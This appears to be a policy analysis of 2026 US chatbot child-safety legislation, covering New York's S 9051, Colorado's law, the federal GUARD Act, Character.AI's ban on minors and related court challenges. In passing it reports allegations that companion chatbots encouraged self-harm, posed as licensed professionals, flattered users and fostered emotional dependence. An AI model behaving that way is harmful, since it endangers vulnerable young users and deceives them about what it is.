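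The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors, but it does not ban minors from chatbots. The law covers almost any general-purpose chatbot, because it applies to generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else.

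Many of the 12 features resemble items on California's list, but New York goes further in several ways. California bars excessive praise, while New York bars flattery of any kind. New York also bars output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it prefers *Macbeth* to *Hamlet* may break the law. Under New York's law, a feature is unsafe if it generates the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, even if the operator took reasonable precautions.

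The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. It bars the chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a girl says on Monday that she wants to die, the chatbot must not consider this on Tuesday, even to handle an ambiguous message more carefully. California also restricts memory by default, but it makes an exception for information necessary for a child's safety.

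Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her criticism is fair, and the rules on opinions and flattery are good examples of the problem. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, though his group helped develop it.

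In May, the Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) argued that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The final version still covers those tools, and some companies may well block minors rather than redesign a product. But a homework helper with no persona, opinions or flattery would remain legal.

Before an operator provides any of the 12 features, it must use an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. It can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are under 18. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must normally delete the age data immediately. These privacy rules address some of the trade groups' concerns.

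| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York's S 9051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors; minors who suffer actual harm, or their parents | Attorney general |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalties of up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child; actual damages for families | Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |
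| Maximum penalty if one breach affects 2,000 minors | No civil penalty | $10 million or $30 million | $50 million, if each minor counts as a violation |

New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Families cannot sue under the new law, so enforcement will depend on the attorney general's budget and priorities.

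### Colorado, Washington and the rest

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. An earlier edition by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, a few of them from 2025. Adam's Law and S 9051 bring the total to at least 18.

Reminders are the most common measure, but states differ on who receives them and how often:

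| Reminder | States in the tracker |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Every hour, for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Washington |
| Every three hours, for minors | California (SB 243), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |

Washington's law also restricts sycophancy, according to the tracker.

Colorado comes closer to California's new approach. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires operators to estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. For users they know to be minors, operators may not offer points or rewards for engagement. They must also take "technically feasible" measures against sexually explicit output and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and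 provide tools for managing privacy and account settings. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy Colorado and California.

*New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* (Murray, 2026) reported that Juliana Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the Colorado bill. She argued that the bill's phrase "technically feasible" defers too much to technology companies. A strict court might read it to require any possible safeguard, whatever it costs, while a lenient one might accept a company's word that nothing better exists. Montoya's concern is reasonable because the companies know far more than a court about what is possible. Polis signed the bill on 29 May.

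### Google's part in the state bills

The campaign group Tech Oversight, in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, alleged that Google lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill. The public evidence shows influence but not authorship. In March, Transformer compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six had a similar structure to Oregon's law but were more favourable to companies:

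- Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have helped Google and Meta.
- They limited lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which an operator had to treat a user as a minor.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes at a Hawaii hearing. Bagchi said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not respond to Transformer's questions.

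Similar wording across six states suggests that the drafters had a common source, but legislators also copy each other's bills without lobbyists' help. Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska passed a different one. Legislators kept amending the bills after March, so the March versions are a poor guide to the final laws.

### Court challenges

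States can sue chatbot companies without using these new laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, ABC News reported.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has sued on First Amendment grounds to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, 2026). The case matters for chatbots because S 9051 borrows that act's age-assurance methods. S 9051 has a fallback standard if a court blocks the rules on those methods, but NetChoice's arguments against age checks might also work against that standard.

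NetChoice has also challenged New York's mental health warnings for social media, arguing that they force companies to express the state's views. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. That ruling makes SB 243's warning that chatbots may be unsuitable for minors seem more vulnerable to a legal challenge. A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend, because it states an undisputed fact.

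New York's ban on opinions and flattery seems the most vulnerable of these rules to a First Amendment challenge, since it depends directly on what the chatbot says. The state could argue that it is regulating a product's design, since the law calls the 12 items "design features". But Judge Conway distinguished an app's features from the ideas its characters express, and an opinion about *Hamlet* is hard to classify as a feature.

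## The GUARD Act and Character.AI's own ban on minors

California and New York let minors use chatbots under restrictions. The federal GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions, its term for chatbots that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2026).

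The committee replaced the bill's whole text. The version it reported on 11 May, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), is narrower than the original in most respects but has higher fines. Much of the published criticism is about the original.

| Subject | Original, October 2025 | Committee version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
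| AI companion | A chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of several listed ways |
| Who needs an account and proof of age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Existing accounts | Frozen until users prove their age | The same, but only for AI companions |
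| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual-content offence | The chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | The chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or describes it to them erotically |
| Self-harm and violence offence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing it, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
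| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

### Which chatbots are AI companions

Under the committee's definition, an AI companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". It must also do at least one of the following:

- persistently respond in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to them
- engage in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures
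- keep up a persistent identity or character, and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

A role-play app like Character.AI clearly fits the GUARD Act's definition of an AI companion, because its characters are persistent and fictional, and many of them act as the user's friend or partner. A character that only narrates a detective story might fall outside the definition, but a company that lets users invent any character would have difficulty preventing them from creating companions.

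The bill would usually let minors use a homework tutor. A tutor that gives only contextual replies and can discuss only algebra isn't an AI chatbot under the bill. One that can discuss other subjects has to make the disclosures described below, but minors can use it as long as it sticks to schoolwork. It risks being barred to minors if the developer gives it a name and a warm personality, and it asks the same pupil every afternoon how she is feeling.

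General assistants are the hardest to classify. ChatGPT can meet the definition without flirting or playing a character. If a 16-year-old tells it for weeks that he is lonely and it replies with sympathy, it is arguably simulating an emotional interaction that involves his disclosures. Adam Raine's parents allege something similar. The bill's text has no exemption for general assistants, although Medill News Service reported that the bill distinguishes AI companions from chatbots like ChatGPT.

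California's SB 243 covers systems based on what they are capable of, rather than what they actually do, which is the test in the GUARD Act. An assistant that could play a girlfriend but reliably refuses would probably be covered in California and exempt under the federal bill. That exemption gives companies a reason to train their assistants to refuse. Uncertainty about coverage is a bigger problem under the GUARD Act, because a company with an AI companion would have to turn away all minors and check the age of every adult, whereas SB 243 requires a covered company to add notices and a crisis protocol.

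### Accounts and proof of age

The act would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove their age when they signed up, and companies would have to re-verify everyone periodically. The bill doesn't specify how often, although The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to produce proof every time they talked to an AI companion.

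Companies could accept government identification, age information from a bank, operating system or app store that had checked the user's identification, or any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult. Typing in a birth date or sharing a device with a known adult would not be enough. The rule on shared devices is somewhat at odds with the use of operating-system accounts, because a child who borrows an adult's phone may be identified as an adult. California's age signal has the same problem.

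Companies would have to collect as little age data as possible, encrypt it in transit and delete it when they no longer needed it. They could not sell or share it. These rules don't cover conversations, so they would not have stopped Character.AI from putting its users' chats up for sale.

### Disclosures

The GUARD Act would require every publicly available AI chatbot, including general assistants, to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human. A chatbot could not claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asked whether it was. The original bill would also have required the notice every 30 minutes, but the committee's version would require it for adults only at the start.

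Chatbots also could not pose as licensed professionals, as Garcia alleges her son's companion chatbot did. They would have to disclose, at the start of each conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals", that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The bill makes no exception for a chatbot that a clinic uses to deliver real therapy, so that chatbot would apparently have to make the same disclosure even though it would be false.

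The bill does not require a crisis protocol. If an adult told an AI companion that he wanted to die, federal law would not require the companion to refer him to a hotline. Nor would it require a referral if a minor said the same to a general assistant that falls outside the bill's definition of an AI companion.

### Crimes, penalties and enforcement

The two new offences apply to all AI chatbots. One covers erotic descriptions as well as images, so it would include written role-play. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-harm, homicide or imminent violence.

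A company would be guilty only if it made the chatbot available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it behaves in one of these ways. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk. A company that released a character after its own tests showed the character urging teenagers to cut themselves would clearly risk conviction. A single failure that nobody had reason to expect would probably not be a crime.

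Any language model "poses a risk" of producing sexual content, so the original offence could have covered almost every developer that understood its own product. The committee's version requires the chatbot to actually produce such content. The committee also replaced "encourages, promotes, or coerces" with the narrower "solicits, induces, or coerces". The bot's alleged remarks to J.F. about self-harm sound more like encouragement than solicitation.

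The US attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on accounts, disclosures and minors' access. If a company let in 2,000 minors and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $500 million (2,000 × $250,000), ten times the equivalent figure in New York. The bill doesn't specify how to count violations, and its only provision on the question is circular: each violation "shall be considered a separate violation".

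State attorneys general could seek injunctions but not penalties, and families could not sue under the act. When reporters asked Hawley about a private right of action, he said there was "more to do" on enforcement, and Blumenthal agreed (Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025)). Hawley also promoted the bill by pointing to its lack of a private right of action, calling it "incredibly modest".

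### Privacy, breadth and parents' choice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticized the original bill as a surveillance measure. It argued that age checks create databases that hackers want, link people's conversations to their legal identities, and shut out users who avoid identifying themselves, such as dissidents and abuse survivors. It also warned that teenagers could lose access to homework help, customer service and search engines.

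The committee's version partly addresses the privacy objection, because people who use a chatbot for homework or shopping no longer have to prove their age unless it is an AI companion. The objection still applies to adults who use AI companions, who may be discussing things they would tell nobody else. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave Medill News Service the example of someone asking about a sensitive medical issue. Alex Padilla, a US senator from California (not the state senator who wrote SB 243), voted for the bill but said the age checks needed fine-tuning.

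EFF's warning about excessive caution also remains plausible. In a later post that The Record quoted, the group predicted that companies facing large fines "won't parse small distinctions" and might block minors entirely. Makers of general assistants have a reason to do so because their products could fall under the emotional-disclosure clause.

The sponsors reply that the bill is narrow. At the committee meeting, Hawley said it does not ban chatbots altogether and that companies can still offer children age-appropriate products for learning and leisure (Joe Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, for the privacy association IAPP). Senator Ted Cruz voted for the bill but immediately asked for revisions, citing a Texas school that he said had achieved extraordinary results with AI. Hawley's answer works for a school's reading tutor but less well for ChatGPT,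 unless OpenAI offers minors a version that avoids emotional conversations.

ITIF, a technology think tank, objects to the ban even where it clearly applies. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that AI companions can help young people by acting as coaches or therapists, or by letting them practise social skills. It also notes that parents could not consent on a child's behalf, and that the bill treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike. I think the lack of parental consent is the bill's weakest point on policy grounds, since a parent who has watched a shy 17-year-old benefit from an AI companion would have no say.

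The two sides disagree about how young people use these products. ITIF asserts that most treat them as a tool and don't confuse them with a friend. In the press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office announcing the bill, Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers turn to chatbots as a substitute for friendship, and Hawley said that more than 70% of American children use "these AI products". If both figures were right, nearly every young user would be replacing friends with a chatbot, which is hard to believe. Neither side cited a study for these claims.

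ITIF's preferred alternative is a "child flag". *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes that parents set it once on a child's device and that apps with age-restricted content check for it. Adults would not have to identify themselves. But the flag would protect only children whose parents set it, because apps would mistake a teenager with an unflagged device for an adult.

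### What the Paxton ruling settles

NetChoice, the trade group challenging New York's social media laws, called the GUARD Act's age checks a violation of fundamental constitutional rights. Hawley called the industry's free-speech arguments "absurd." His best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court reasoned that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental.

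After *Paxton*, a company can't defeat an age check in court merely by showing that adults have to pass it too. The ruling also supports the bill's offence on sexual content. It doesn't settle whether Congress may keep minors from conversations that aren't sexual, such as an AI companion consoling a 16-year-old after a bad exam. Minors have First Amendment rights of their own, and in 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling them violent video games.

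Roll Call also noted that the Court later refused to block a Mississippi law requiring age checks for social media while an appeal continued. That is weaker support, because the refusal did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

ITIF argues that the GUARD Act would fail in court because it is not content-neutral. I find this fairly persuasive, since whether a chatbot is an AI companion depends partly on whether its words suggest affection. A court that accepted the argument would normally demand a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. The bill's findings include a "compelling governmental interest" in protecting children, but parental consent is an obvious less restrictive alternative to a ban. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told Medill News Service that the government has a strong chance of winning, because chatbot companies have a more "diluted" speech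 interest than social media companies. That depends on the question Judge Conway left open in May 2025. If a court struck down the ban on minors, a severability clause that the committee added would keep the rest of the act in force.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

A Character.AI spokesperson applauded Senators Hawley and Blumenthal for their leadership but did not endorse the GUARD Act, saying the company was still reviewing the specifics. On 29 October 2025, the day after the senators introduced the bill, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November.

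Character.AI first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It promised to replace chat with tools for making videos, stories and streams with characters. To identify minors, it planned to combine its own age-assurance model with outside services such as Persona. If these weren't enough, it could use facial recognition or government identification, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

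Education Week (2025) suggested that the bill "may have already had an impact". The company can hardly have planned its ban overnight, but it could have known about the bill in advance, because Hawley had been circulating a draft earlier that month (Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*). It also faced lawsuits, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and SB 243's start date of 1 January, so the timing alone can't establish how much each of these pressures contributed to the ban.

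In its announcement, quoted in Futurism's *Scratch That*, Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and regulators' questions, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It did not mention the lawsuits. With the phrase about content controls, the company acknowledged the sponsors' main concern, that the relationship itself may harm a child even if the chatbot never produces forbidden content.

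Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect users' privacy, and that the design features behind emotional dependence would still affect adults.

The ban took effect on 25 November, according to a guide by Australia's eSafety Commissioner. It is unclear how many minors still got through. Users entered their own birth dates and could easily fake them, according to a guide on the Welsh government's education site, Hwb, written while the company was still preparing the ban. The new system therefore had to find children who had already passed as adults. The count of 2.1 million registered minors in the bankruptcy case doesn't show whether the system found them, because it leaves out any child the company took for an adult.

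Some experts worried about the children the system did catch. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that bioethicist Jodi Halpern asked California's public health department to warn parents to watch their children once the ban was complete. Character.AI had reduced access over four weeks and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources, whereas the GUARD Act would freeze every account on a single day. Companies would have 180 days to prepare users, but the bill doesn't require them to.

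### Rival bills and preemption

The Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to advance the bill, which 19 senators from both parties have cosponsored. Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced a House companion, H.R. 8623, around the same time. In late June, the full Senate had still not voted on its version.

On 29 June the House passed a different measure, a package of online safety rules called the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). The package requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is far weaker than barring minors. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills of its own, some aimed at chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears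 Panel*.

Other senators would let minors use chatbots under supervision. The CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require parental consent before a minor could open an account. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes optional family accounts that let parents monitor use. Teenagers without a family account would be kept on the most protective settings. Committee staff told Axios they wanted a bill that courts would not strike down on First Amendment grounds. The bill addresses ITIF's complaint about parents, but not EFF's objections. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate.

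The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, resembles California's Adam's Law. It would require risk assessments, annual independent audits and crisis protocols that include alerts to parents, and would stop chatbots from mimicking emotions to isolate children or make them dependent (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). Curtis and Schiff also cosponsor the CHATBOT Act, so they apparently consider the two bills compatible.

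The GUARD Act preserves any state law that is "at least as protective of users". A company could argue that Adam's Law is less protective, because it lets 15-year-olds use companion chatbots. But it could obey both laws by barring 15-year-olds from AI companions and applying California's rules to chatbots outside the federal definition. SB 243's crisis protocol would still matter for adults.

ITIF criticises the GUARD Act for leaving a patchwork of state laws in place. The House package also has no language overriding state AI laws, but 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections for children. A Senate draft that emerged in September would override state AI laws, while also creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).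 Without an exception for child safety, it could displace SB 243, Adam's Law and New York's S 9051.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
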